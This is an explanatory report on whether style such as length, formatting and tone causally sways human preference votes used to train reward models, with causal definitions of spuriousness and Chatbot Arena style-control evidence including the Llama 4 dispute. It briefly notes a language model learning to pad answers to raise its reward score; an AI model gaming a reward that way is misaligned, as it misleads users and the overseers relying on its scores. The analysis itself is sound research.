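# Spurious correlation and real influence: how style affects human preference labels for language model answers

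## Why longer or better-formatted answers may win: three causal routes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn part of their behaviour from human choices. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

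*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on attempts to correct reward models, reports that longer answers are systematically over-represented among those raters choose. The imbalance can be small. In three datasets of paired answers studied by Singhal, Xu and colleagues in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the longer answer won in 55.7% of pairs where people judged answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% where upvotes on a technical forum decided the winner, and 63.1% in a synthetic set. Training the language model on scores derived from these preferences made its answers longer in all three settings.

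Style here means how an answer presents its material, including its length, lists, bold text, emojis, tone and air of confidence. Quality means how well the answer serves the person who asked, and people disagree about what that includes. Style may lead people to vote for an answer, or it may only be present in answers that win for other reasons. Developers who suspect that a reward model favours longer answers can try to remove the preference, but whether that fixes a flaw or removes something useful depends on how the preference arose.

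### From a choice to a score

A preference label is a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose. Write x for the prompt and y and y′ for the two answers. The usual theory, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set it out, supposes that the rater privately attaches a reward r to each answer, which nobody else can observe, and that the label depends on the two rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from statistical work on paired comparisons in 1952, turns the gap between them into a probability:

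P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance that a rater picks the first answer depends only on how far its reward exceeds the other's. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Raters can therefore pick the answer with the lower reward, but they do so less often as the gap widens.

To build a reward model, developers put a neural network r_θ in place of the unknown r and choose its parameters θ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser of each pair, that means minimising

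−Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

over all the pairs. Training pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently has the wrong way round. Only differences count. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no predicted vote, so a score of 3 means nothing until there is another answer to compare it with.

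The formula has no term for why an answer won. Suppose that the longer answer wins 62% of the time and that length is the only feature a reward model can pick up. The best fit then gives the longer answer a lead of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, whatever the raters' reasons were. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

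### What leads to a vote

A causal graph helps distinguish the possible reasons. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if changing the first would change the second with everything else held fixed. A path is a chain of these arrows through which one variable affects another.

In a causal diagram of preference labels, the prompt and the answering model each have arrows to the answer's content and its style. A question about tax law and a request for a poem call for different things, and models differ in what they know and how they write. Content affects quality, which affects the rater's impression. The label comes from comparing that impression with the one the rival answer made. Two further arrows are open to dispute, one from style to quality and one from style directly to the rater's impression.

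If we remove both disputed arrows, style has no effect on the label. The two can still be associated, because the answering model influences both. A stronger model gets more facts right and also happens to write longer answers with more headings. Annotators choose its answers for the facts, so longer answers with more headings win more often. This co-occurrence is a case of confounding, the general term for an association produced by a common cause.

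Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, audited a dataset in which human annotators chose the more accurate of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. Seven systems wrote the descriptions, and their win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which system wrote a description with 99.5% accuracy, against 14.3% for guessing. A rule that always picked the system with the better record, without using the text or the video, agreed with the human label on 66% of pairs. In data like these, the habits of a frequent winner will correlate with winning whether or not any annotator cared about them. The audit does not establish why the frequent winners won, and their style may have been part of the reason.

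The rater can also be the common cause. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who write their own prompts and then judge the replies. These experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other users do. An analyst who pooled their votes with everyone else's could wrongly conclude that jargon pleases people in general, rather than the experts who tend to be shown it.

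Style can also affect the label by making an answer more useful to the reader. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a table makes four phone contracts easier to compare. Longer answers are usually more useful because they contain more information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims to remove length bias, but acknowledges that people often favour more detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and that users sometimes ask for length outright. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones, in line with a measure of how much information each contained. This result illustrates how the route could work, but it is weak evidence about people because GPT-4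 made the judgements.

The causal role of length is ambiguous in a way that the role of formatting mostly is not. Detail is part of content, so one could also say that content makes an answer both longer and more useful, and that length itself has no effect on usefulness. Which description fits depends on what "changing the length" means. A writer asked for 300 words instead of 100 will usually add content, and in that sense length does bring detail. Adding words without adding content is a different change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a paper on measuring what reward models respond to, accepts that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable and notes that a different rewriting instruction in effect alters a different attribute.

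In the remaining route, influence on judgment alone, style changes the rater's impression of an answer without changing its quality. A hurried rater may take length as a sign of care, or a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with better or more comprehensive ones. The extra words then change the vote without helping the reader.

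Published graphs disagree about which of these arrows exist, and shared vocabulary can obscure the disagreement. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats length as a confounding factor. It attributes the link between length and an answer's other features to a shared cause or to biases in data collection, such as annotators being inclined to favour longer sentences. But if an annotator favours longer sentences, length is influencing the label, and "confounding" is a poor word for that. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a correction to a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers, calls length an "undesirable mediator" and places it on a path from the answering model to the judge's preference, so on its graph length does affect that preference. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues,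 2025) draws no path from features such as length and formatting to the true reward. This openly stated assumption rules out the possibility that such features influence preferences by making an answer more useful.

### One percentage, three worlds

A made-up example shows how little the headline figure reveals. In each of three worlds, the longer answer wins 62% of the time.

In world A, raters care about accuracy and nothing else. They pick the better answer 80% of the time. The more accurate models happen to be the wordier ones, so the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. The longer answer wins when it is better and the rater gets it right, and also when it is worse and the rater gets it wrong:

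0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

In world A, length co-occurs with preference but doesn't influence it. In world B, length influences only the raters' judgment, and they pick the longer answer 62% of the time whatever its quality. In world C, length influences preference only through usefulness. The longer answer contains more useful detail, and raters pick the more detailed answer 62% of the time because of that detail.

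Someone who knew only the lengths and the votes could not tell which world the data came from. Yet the better answer gets the vote 80% of the time in world A and only about 55% of the time in world B, with the same mix of pairs (0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38).

Padding, meaning added words that carry no further useful information, can help distinguish world B from worlds A and C. Suppose raters choose between an answer and a padded version of it. The padded version wins 50% of the time in world A, because the accuracy has not changed, and in world C, because the detail has not changed. In world B it wins 62% of the time. Real padding could win less than 50% of the time if it irritates the reader. When Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4's answers three times over, which adds length and no information, the win rate dropped below 50%, though again with an AI judge.

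To distinguish world A from world C, one has to add useful detail rather than padding, without changing the answer's accuracy. The expanded answer still wins only 50% of the time in world A, where raters judge only accuracy, but wins 62% of the time in world C.

| | World A: accurate answers happen to be longer | World B: raters favour length itself | World C: length carries useful detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
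| Longer answer wins in the original pairs | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Padded version beats the original | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Version with added useful detail beats the original | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Longer answer wins after the better answer becomes longer in only 30% of pairs | 38% | 62% | depends on whether length still brings detail |

The last row describes a change in the models. Suppose the most accurate ones start to write tersely, so that the better answer is the longer one in only 30% of pairs. The raters are the same people with the same habits. In world A the longer answer now wins

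0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38

of the time, so the association has reversed. In world B it still wins 62%. A reward model that had learned from the old pairs to give longer answers a lead of 0.49 would now favour the losing answer in most of world A's pairs, and would go on predicting world B's votes as well as before.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar deliberately produced a failure of this sort. They generated labels from a known formula, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two features correlated in the training data. With a training correlation of 0.9, the reward model predicted 67.6% of labels correctly on new pairs similar to the training data and 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. Both features affected these labels, so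 this is not world A, but the failure has the same cause. When two features nearly always appear together, the data contain little information about how much each contributes.

Changing the models that write the answers can expose a co-occurrence, but it cannot show that an influence is a good one. In world B, the raters' taste for length is as stable under such a change as the raters' taste for accuracy in world A. World B is therefore a counterexample to any general rule that whatever survives a change of models is worth learning. Srivastava and colleagues assume something close to this rule. On their account, the relation between quality and reward would stay fixed if other people labelled the answers or other models wrote them, while correlations that involve style might shift.

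In principle, one could tell the two worlds apart without experiments by controlling for quality. Among pairs in which the shorter answer is better, the longer answer wins 20% of the time in world A and 62% in world B. In world A, a reward model that measured quality perfectly would learn to put all its weight on quality and none on length. If it measured quality only roughly, length would still help predict what that measurement missed, so the model would put some weight on length.

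The method also needs enough pairs in which the higher-quality answer is the shorter one. Such pairs can be scarce. In the original human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of ways to assess quality, the longer output was the higher-quality one 99.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that if quality and a stylistic feature correlate perfectly, standard training cannot determine whether the feature affects the label. Weight can move from one to the other, suitably rescaled, without changing any predicted vote, so more votes of the same kind would not help.

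Actual votes probably mix all three worlds, in proportions that vary with the task and the rater. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from a French government website where users compare anonymous chatbots, but could not separate the effect of presentation on users from the tendency of stronger models to write clearer structure as part of a better answer. The right experiment can show which routes operate and how strongly, but not which ones a reward model should follow. However many votes they collected, a developer who knew for certain that the votes came from world B would still have to choose between a reward model that predicts those votes faithfully and one that ignores the raters' taste for length.

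## Does a style that really sways raters count as a spurious correlation?

Reward model researchers often call length and formatting "spurious" features. Whether they are spurious depends on the definition, and the definitions in use differ most on the case where raters really do favour longer answers. We can test the definitions on the three imagined worlds. Accurate answers happen to be longer in world A, raters favour length itself in world B, and length brings useful detail in world C.

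### Correlation without causation

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious when neither affects the other. It can arise from coincidence or a common cause. Simon (1954), in *Spurious Correlation*, tied the idea to an explicit causal model. To tell whether a correlation is spurious, an analyst has to add variables and equations, and make enough assumptions to estimate the enlarged system. The correlation is genuine if the two original variables are causally related in that system.

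By this standard, the correlation between length and votes is spurious in world A and genuine in worlds B and C. So if a style really sways raters, its correlation with their votes is not spurious, even if the influence is unwelcome.

A common check is to hold a third variable fixed and see whether the correlation disappears. The correlation between length and votes disappears in world A among answers of equal accuracy, and in world C among answers of equal detail. But accuracy and length share a cause in world A (the answering model), whereas detail in world C lies on the path from length to the vote. An analyst needs an experiment, or an assumption about which variables cause which, to tell the two cases apart.

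Some work on reward models assumes world A. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable, user engagement, that raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length. The simulated preference is twice the content quality plus noise. A regression that has only a noisy measure of quality gives length a weight of about 0.53, so anyone could raise an answer's score just by making it longer. A corrected method brings the weight down to about zero. That is correct for this simulation, which gives length no effect on preference, but it isn't evidence that actual raters are indifferent to length.

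Other researchers keep the causal definition but replace the vote with a different variable. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes spurious factors as those that do not causally influence the "true reward", and gives response length and stylistic bias as examples. The true reward is close to what this report calls quality, which nobody records. Using quality instead of the vote reverses the conclusion about world B. The longer answer is better in 70% of world B's pairs, but adding words to an answer would not improve it. By Simon's test, the correlation between length and quality in world B is therefore spurious, even though the correlation between length and votes is genuine.

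Two researchers could agree on every fact about world B and still disagree about whether length is spurious, because one is thinking of votes and the other of quality. In world C, length's correlations with votes and with quality are both genuine. Anyone who lists length as a spurious factor before looking at the data is therefore assuming that the data do not come from world C. This assumption is easier to defend for some tasks than for others. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* uses the example of mathematics, where an answer can get longer without the solution getting better or worse.

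### Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a popular way of testing language software, which is to change a detail that should not matter and check whether the prediction changes. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same result for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

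Let X be the text, Y the label, and Z the feature that an analyst wants to rule out. X(z) is the text we would have seen if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Definition 1.1 calls a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, ignoring cases of probability zero. X(z) and X(z′) form a counterfactual pair, two versions of one text that are meant to differ in a single feature. For preference labels, X would be a prompt with its two answers and Z could be how wordy an answering model sets out to be. A reward model that is invariant to wordiness gives the terse and the wordy version of an answer the same score.

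The label Y does not appear in this definition. A reward model can satisfy it whether or not raters care about length, so invariance by itself tells us nothing about raters. To connect the two, Veitch and colleagues divide the text into parts according to their causal roles:

- A part that Z does not affect, though it may affect the label. In worlds A and B this includes whether the facts are right.
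- A part that does not affect the label, though Z may affect it. In world A the extra words belong here.
- A shared part, which Z affects and which in turn affects the label. In world B this is the sheer bulk of the answer, and in world C it is the added detail.

The analyst does not have to say what each part consists of, which would be hopeless for most texts. The paper's example of the shared part involves length and matches world C, with product reviews in place of chatbot answers. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which other shoppers then find more helpful.

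The feature and the label can also be associated for reasons outside the text. Books may attract more positive reviews than other products, and people who buy books may be quicker to mark any review as helpful. Selection can have the same effect. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then horror will be associated with high ratings in the data.

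Definition 2.3 picks out the case in which such outside reasons account for the whole association. Write N for the part of the text that Z does not affect. The association between Y and Z is purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | N, Z

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given that we know". Once we know N and Z, in other words, the rest of the text tells us nothing more about the label. Veitch and colleagues add a gloss: if the outside association did not exist, N would be enough to estimate Y.

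World A fits because the facts belong to N and nothing else in the text affects votes. Worlds B and C do not fit, because the shared part affects votes in both.

When the feature is length, whether the formula holds depends on how Z is defined. If Z were the exact word count, it would capture everything that raters in world B respond to, and the formula would hold even though length sways them. Defining Z as the model's target wordiness avoids this problem, because actual answers vary around the target and raters react to the actual answer. In one of their experiments, Veitch and colleagues similarly treat negation words as a sign of whether the writer intended to use negation.

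They do not conclude that every other kind of association is acceptable. They call deciding whether a dependence is spurious a "problem-specific judgement", even when the dependence runs through the text itself, and each analyst has to make that judgement for a particular use. Using a film's genre to predict its rating, for example, may be reasonable in one application and unreasonable in another. A developer in world B can therefore call length spurious and demand invariance to it, but this choice doesn't follow from the data alone.

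### What invariance guarantees, and when

An invariant model might keep working when the data change, which would be a practical reason to prefer it. Theorem 4.2 in the same paper gives such a guarantee for new data that have the same causal graph and the same overall distribution of labels as the training data, and differ only in the common cause or in how examples were selected. In that case, the invariant predictor that performs best on the training data also performs best among invariant predictors on the new data, so a developer can find it without seeing any of the new data.

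The theorem's conditions depend on the direction of causation. When a film critic has a star rating in mind and writes a review to explain it, the label causes the text, and the theorem needs no further conditions. With preference labels, the text influences the label, because a rater reads two answers and then chooses, just as a shopper reads a review before marking it as helpful. In this direction, the theorem requires the association to be purely spurious and the outside association to come from selection alone or from a common cause alone. If it comes from a common cause, the contributions of the text and of that cause to the label must be additive. The Bradley-Terry model adds contributions inside the reward gap, before the curve σ turns the gap into a probability, so a common cause that acted on votes directly would generally violate this last requirement.

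Even world A does not fit the theory perfectly. The theory assumes that the part of the text which Z does not affect is also statistically unrelated to Z. In world A, accuracy and length are correlated because the more accurate models also tend to write longer answers. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their work, and warn that when it fails, their procedure will discard more information than necessary. For world A, simple arithmetic can replace the theorem. A reward model that scored accuracy and ignored length would predict 80% of votes in the original pairs, and still 80% after the accurate models had become the terse ones.

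World B lies outside the theorem because length really moves the labels, and the cost of invariance there is easy to work out. A reward model that always backs the longer answer predicts 62% of votes, before and after the change in the models. One that has to ignore length can only go by quality. If it backs the better answer, it predicts about 55% of votes in the original pairs, and once the better answer is the longer one in only 30% of pairs it predicts

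0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.186 + 0.266 ≈ 0.45

of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. Ignoring length made the model a poorer predictor of the raters on the old data and on the new.

In a similar general result, Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance when the association is purely spurious, the theorem's other conditions hold, and, as a technical requirement, no value of the feature completely determines the label. This is not true in general, because an invariant predictor leaves out the shared part of the text even when that part would be useful in every setting.

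Their experiments show this trade-off in a favourable case. They trained the language model BERT to predict whether shoppers found Amazon clothing reviews helpful, and created a link between sentiment and helpfulness by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. When they reversed the link in the test data, ordinary training produced a model that could do worse than chance. Models trained towards invariance did better on the altered data but somewhat worse on data like their training data. The researchers gave up a little accuracy for protection against a link that they had imposed from outside the text and could reverse at will. In world B, a developer would lose accuracy without gaining that protection.

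Anyone who wants invariance to length in world B therefore needs a reason other than predicting votes. They could argue that votes measure quality poorly, or that padding wastes readers' time even when it wins their votes.

### What correlations leave open

The causal definitions demand knowledge that developers seldom have, which makes a purely statistical one tempting. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, calls the pairing of a label y with an attribute a spurious whenever

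P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

so that any attribute which changes the odds of a label qualifies. Length qualifies in all three worlds. So does accuracy in world A, where the more accurate answer wins 80% of the time instead of 50%. *UNMASK* uses the definition to gather suspects and then runs a causal analysis to see which of them a trained classifier relies on, and a wide net does little harm at that stage. A developer who took it as a list of what a reward model should ignore would have to ignore everything worth learning.

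Matt Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in language understanding, every simple correlation between a single feature, such as a word, and a label is spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies with a toy grammar whose sentences consist of a dish, a linking phrase and a description, as in "the pizza was delicious". Only the linking phrase and the description affect the sentiment. A parameter α controls how often pizza appears in positive sentences and sushi in negative ones. At α = 0.4, 70% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts the label, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change the sentiment.

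A word can also affect a sentence's sentiment without being correlated with it. Suppose "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative sentences. Then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, although changing either one flips it.

Length can hide in the same way. Imagine raters who pick the better answer 90% of the time when it is the longer one and 70% of the time when it is the shorter one. Length clearly influences these raters. If the better answer is the longer one in a third of pairs, the longer answer wins

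1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

of the time. A search for correlations between length and votes would find nothing, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the raters were indifferent to length.

Correlation is therefore a poor guide in both directions, and Eisenstein adds that nearly every feature of a text will show some correlation with the label. Deciding which correlations are spurious takes domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of how the text and the labels came about, and Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without it. For length, this means knowing the facts that separate the three worlds, such as whether wordier models are also more accurate, whether raters read to the end, and whether the extra words add any information.

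The causal view also has a limit, which Eisenstein points out at the end of the paper. Some researchers would like a model to learn that "delicious" is positive and to put less weight on "wasn't". But both words affect the sentiment, so neither a correlational nor a causal test gives a reason to treat them differently. The same is true of length in world B and accuracy in world A. Both affect votes, and a causal test of votes can't show that one is a more legitimate reason for voting than the other.

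Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separated two kinds of features that researchers call spurious, a distinction that Eisenstein's example suggests. Some are irrelevant to the label, like the director's name in a film review. Replacing Spielberg with someone else doesn't change the sentiment. Others affect the label in a way that depends on the context, like the word "not". A model should not predict a negative review every time "not" appears, but it has to take the word into account to classify reviews correctly.

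Joshi and colleagues make this precise with two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, changing the feature would have changed the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label. Irrelevant features score low on both, while context-dependent features such as "not" have high necessity and low sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency.

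Most of their features are words, but they note that the same analysis covers a feature such as text length. In world A, making an answer the longer of the two changes no votes, so both probabilities are zero and length is 100% spurious. In world B an answer wins 62% of the time when it is the longer one and 38% when it is the shorter one. If becoming longer never costs an answer a vote, the probability of sufficiency is

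(0.62 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.24 / 0.62 ≈ 0.39

and the probability of necessity comes out the same, which makes length about 61% spurious. World C gives 61% if the longer version adds detail and 100% if it adds only padding.

These figures are less decisive than they look, because the same formula gives accuracy in world A a probability of sufficiency of 0.75, and so a spuriousness of 25%. Under the strict definition, any figure above zero makes a feature spurious, so accuracy would be spurious too. Joshi and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict for language, where context can change the effect of almost any feature. They suggest treating features with low spuriousness as non-spurious, but don't say how low it must be. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper about finding concepts inside neural networks, has a related problem. It calls a feature spurious if the feature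 predicts a concept but isn't causally necessary for it. Length causes votes in world B, but many shorter answers still win, so a strict reading of this definition, applied to votes, would make length spurious. It would make accuracy spurious for the same reason.

The distinction between irrelevant and context-dependent features is more useful than the number. Outside the toy worlds, length is probably context-dependent, like the word "not". Someone who asks for a full explanation wants a longer answer than someone who asks for one word, so a reward model has to consider length together with the prompt. Joshi and colleagues found that erasing a context-dependent feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, while such methods worked well for irrelevant features.

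Whether a feature really affects the label also matters for how to test a model. Changing the director's name in a film review should not change the model's prediction, but removing "not" should. To test how a model uses a word like "not", researchers usually look for examples that contain the word but don't have the label it usually goes with. Something else in those examples has to make the usual label wrong, and the model may fail because of that instead. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model scored 56.2% on one such set and 93.6% on another. The harder set also required understanding grammar, such as the passive voice, that was rare in the training data. A test set of long answers that deserve to lose would have the same problem, since their length alone would not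 make them bad.

### How researchers use the word

Most machine-learning researchers do not settle the matter causally at all. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 papers by the reasons they gave for objecting to a correlation. Only 12 of them, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. The rest of the reasons fell under four headings, which Bell and Wang call frames:

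| Frame | A model should use correlations that ... | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 36% |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a human would use for the same task | 18% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could appeal to several frames. Bell and Wang developed the categories on 65 papers, then applied them to 222 more. Their sample covers machine learning broadly, including much work on images, so the shares may differ in research on preference labels.

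By the standard of generalizability, length fails in world A because its link with votes reverses once the accurate models start giving shorter answers. In world B the link survives that change, so length passes, though it could still fail with a different group of raters. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely say which new data they have in mind, and that no correlation holds under all possible conditions. Anyone applying this standard to length therefore has to say whether the models, the raters, or both may change.

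The correlation between length and votes in world C is less reliable under this frame than it seems. Length goes with useful detail as long as writers add words to say more. Once developers train a language model to raise its score, it may learn to add words without detail, and a reward model that used length as a stand-in for detail will then be wrong. In world B, the extra words would still win votes. So if we judge by generalizability to votes, the correlation that comes from raters liking length alone can be the more robust of the two, which is not what most people who use this frame want.

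The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines generalizability with relevance. It mentions the statistical definition, then describes spurious correlations as links between labels and "non-essential" features, and says these links tend to change when the data shift. The two properties can occur separately, since in World B length may be inessential to a good answer but its link with votes is stable.

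In world B, relevance alone will usually exclude length if the task is to judge how good an answer is, but length is relevant if the task is to predict which answer a rater will pick. Researchers often decide what counts as relevant when they design an experiment. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model's scores change when an answer is rewritten to neutralize its formatting, verbosity and tone while preserving its "task-relevant content". This assumes that presentation is not relevant to the task. That seems right for padding, but it is harder to defend for the numbered steps of a recipe, because removing the numbers would preserve all the information and still make the answer worse.

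Bell and Wang make the same complaint about images. The ImageNet dataset gives the label "tench" to a photograph of a person holding up a fish. Everything but the fish is irrelevant only because whoever defined the task put "tench" on the list of permitted labels and left out "angler".

The human-likeness frame gives the opposite answer in world B. Raters there use length when they choose, so a reward model that imitates them should use it too. In world A raters ignore length, so a human-like model would also ignore it. This frame therefore comes closest to the statistical definition, since both depend on what actually influences the rater. Bell and Wang doubt that imitation is always a sensible aim, because people differ from one another and because developers often want machines that avoid human errors of judgment. One could answer that the model should imitate a careful expert rather than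 a hurried rater. But the developer would then be choosing among humans, and would need a reason from outside the frame to do so.

A correlation can be real and stable and still be harmful. Bell and Wang's example is software that detects abusive messages online. Messages that mention minority groups are more often abusive, but software that learns this pattern will also flag innocent mentions of those groups. A developer could similarly object to length in world B if padding wastes readers' time, or to a confident tone if it makes errors more persuasive. This objection is weaker in world C, though a reader in a hurry may still be worse off with the fuller answer.

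| Definition or frame | World A: accurate answers happen to be longer | World B: raters favour length itself | World C: length carries useful detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any dependence between feature and label (*UNMASK*) | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Correlation with votes, without causation (Simon) | Spurious | Genuine | Genuine |
| No causal influence on the true reward (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*) | Spurious | Spurious | Genuine, unless one assumes otherwise |
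| Purely spurious association (Veitch and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Correlations alone (Eisenstein) | Cannot decide | Cannot decide | Cannot decide |
| Spuriousness as 1 minus sufficiency (Joshi and colleagues) | 100% | About 61% | About 61% for added detail, 100% for padding |
| Generalizability | Spurious | Not spurious while the raters stay the same | Not spurious while extra words bring detail |
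| Relevance | Spurious | Spurious if the task is to judge quality, not if it is to predict votes | Detail is relevant, padding is not |
| Human-likeness | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
| Harmfulness | Spurious if favouring length later promotes worse answers | Spurious if padding wastes time or misleads | Usually not spurious |

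## Evidence from large collections of votes

Applying most of these definitions to length requires knowing why raters vote for longer answers. The largest records of votes come from public websites where a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed language models and picks the better one. The operators use the votes to rank the models. Since 2024, several operators have also tried to remove the effect of style from these rankings, and their calculations estimate how strongly each feature of style is associated with winning.

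### How a regression controls for style

These rankings use the Bradley-Terry model in a simpler form than reward models do. Each language model gets a single strength β, which applies to all its answers. Style control adds a term for each difference in style between the two answers on the screen:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here Δ₁ might be the difference in length and Δ₂ the difference in the number of bold phrases. The analyst fits the strengths β and the style coefficients γ together by choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable, then ranks the models by β alone.

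Analysts usually rescale each style difference between two answers so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical gap. If the coefficient for length is 0.25, being one standard deviation longer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.25, or about 1.28. When the two models are equally strong, the longer answer should then win about 56% of the time.

Giving each model its own strength handles the simplest kind of co-occurrence, in which accurate models also tend to be wordy. If raters care only about accuracy, as in world A, the accurate models get high strengths, which account for their wins without any effect of length. Length has a positive coefficient mainly when a model does better with its longer answers than with its shorter ones against the same opponents.

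### Chatbot Arena and its corrections

Chatbot Arena is the best known of these websites. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running it, introduced style control in *Does style matter?*. The method used four features: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

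Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so when a regression omits length, the formatting coefficients include part of length's association with votes.

The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th after controlling for length alone, to 8th after controlling for formatting alone, and to 10th after controlling for both.

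LMSYS hoped that the adjusted strengths would come closer to each model's intrinsic ability, but acknowledged that the analysis was observational and that an unmeasured factor might raise both length and quality. They gave the example of showing the steps in an answer to a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better.

Chen, Chiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and tone. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort each chatbot's replies into five tones from very negative to very positive. With these features added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone remained strongly associated with winning when the team removed length and formatting from the regression, leaving only tone and emojis.

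Arena, the company that now runs the website, published win rates for each pair of tones, but these are harder to interpret. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. The likely explanation is that some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them, and a harsh tone is then part of a useful answer. The win rates also don't adjust for which model wrote each answer, so a cheerful model that is also capable would raise the figures for cheerfulness. Arena warns that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated.

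### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, a dispute arose over an experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had entered. The model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second, but Meta released a different version to the public. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version dropped to fifth with style control switched on. The operators then published more than 2,000 of its battles, in which it consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. They also added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

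Whether Meta broke a rule is less clear than some coverage suggested. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of their policy was not what they expected, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a place on the leaderboard before a model's full public release to confirm in writing that the version on the website is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the model comes off the leaderboard until the company can test it again. Developers may still test several unreleased variants under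 anonymous labels.

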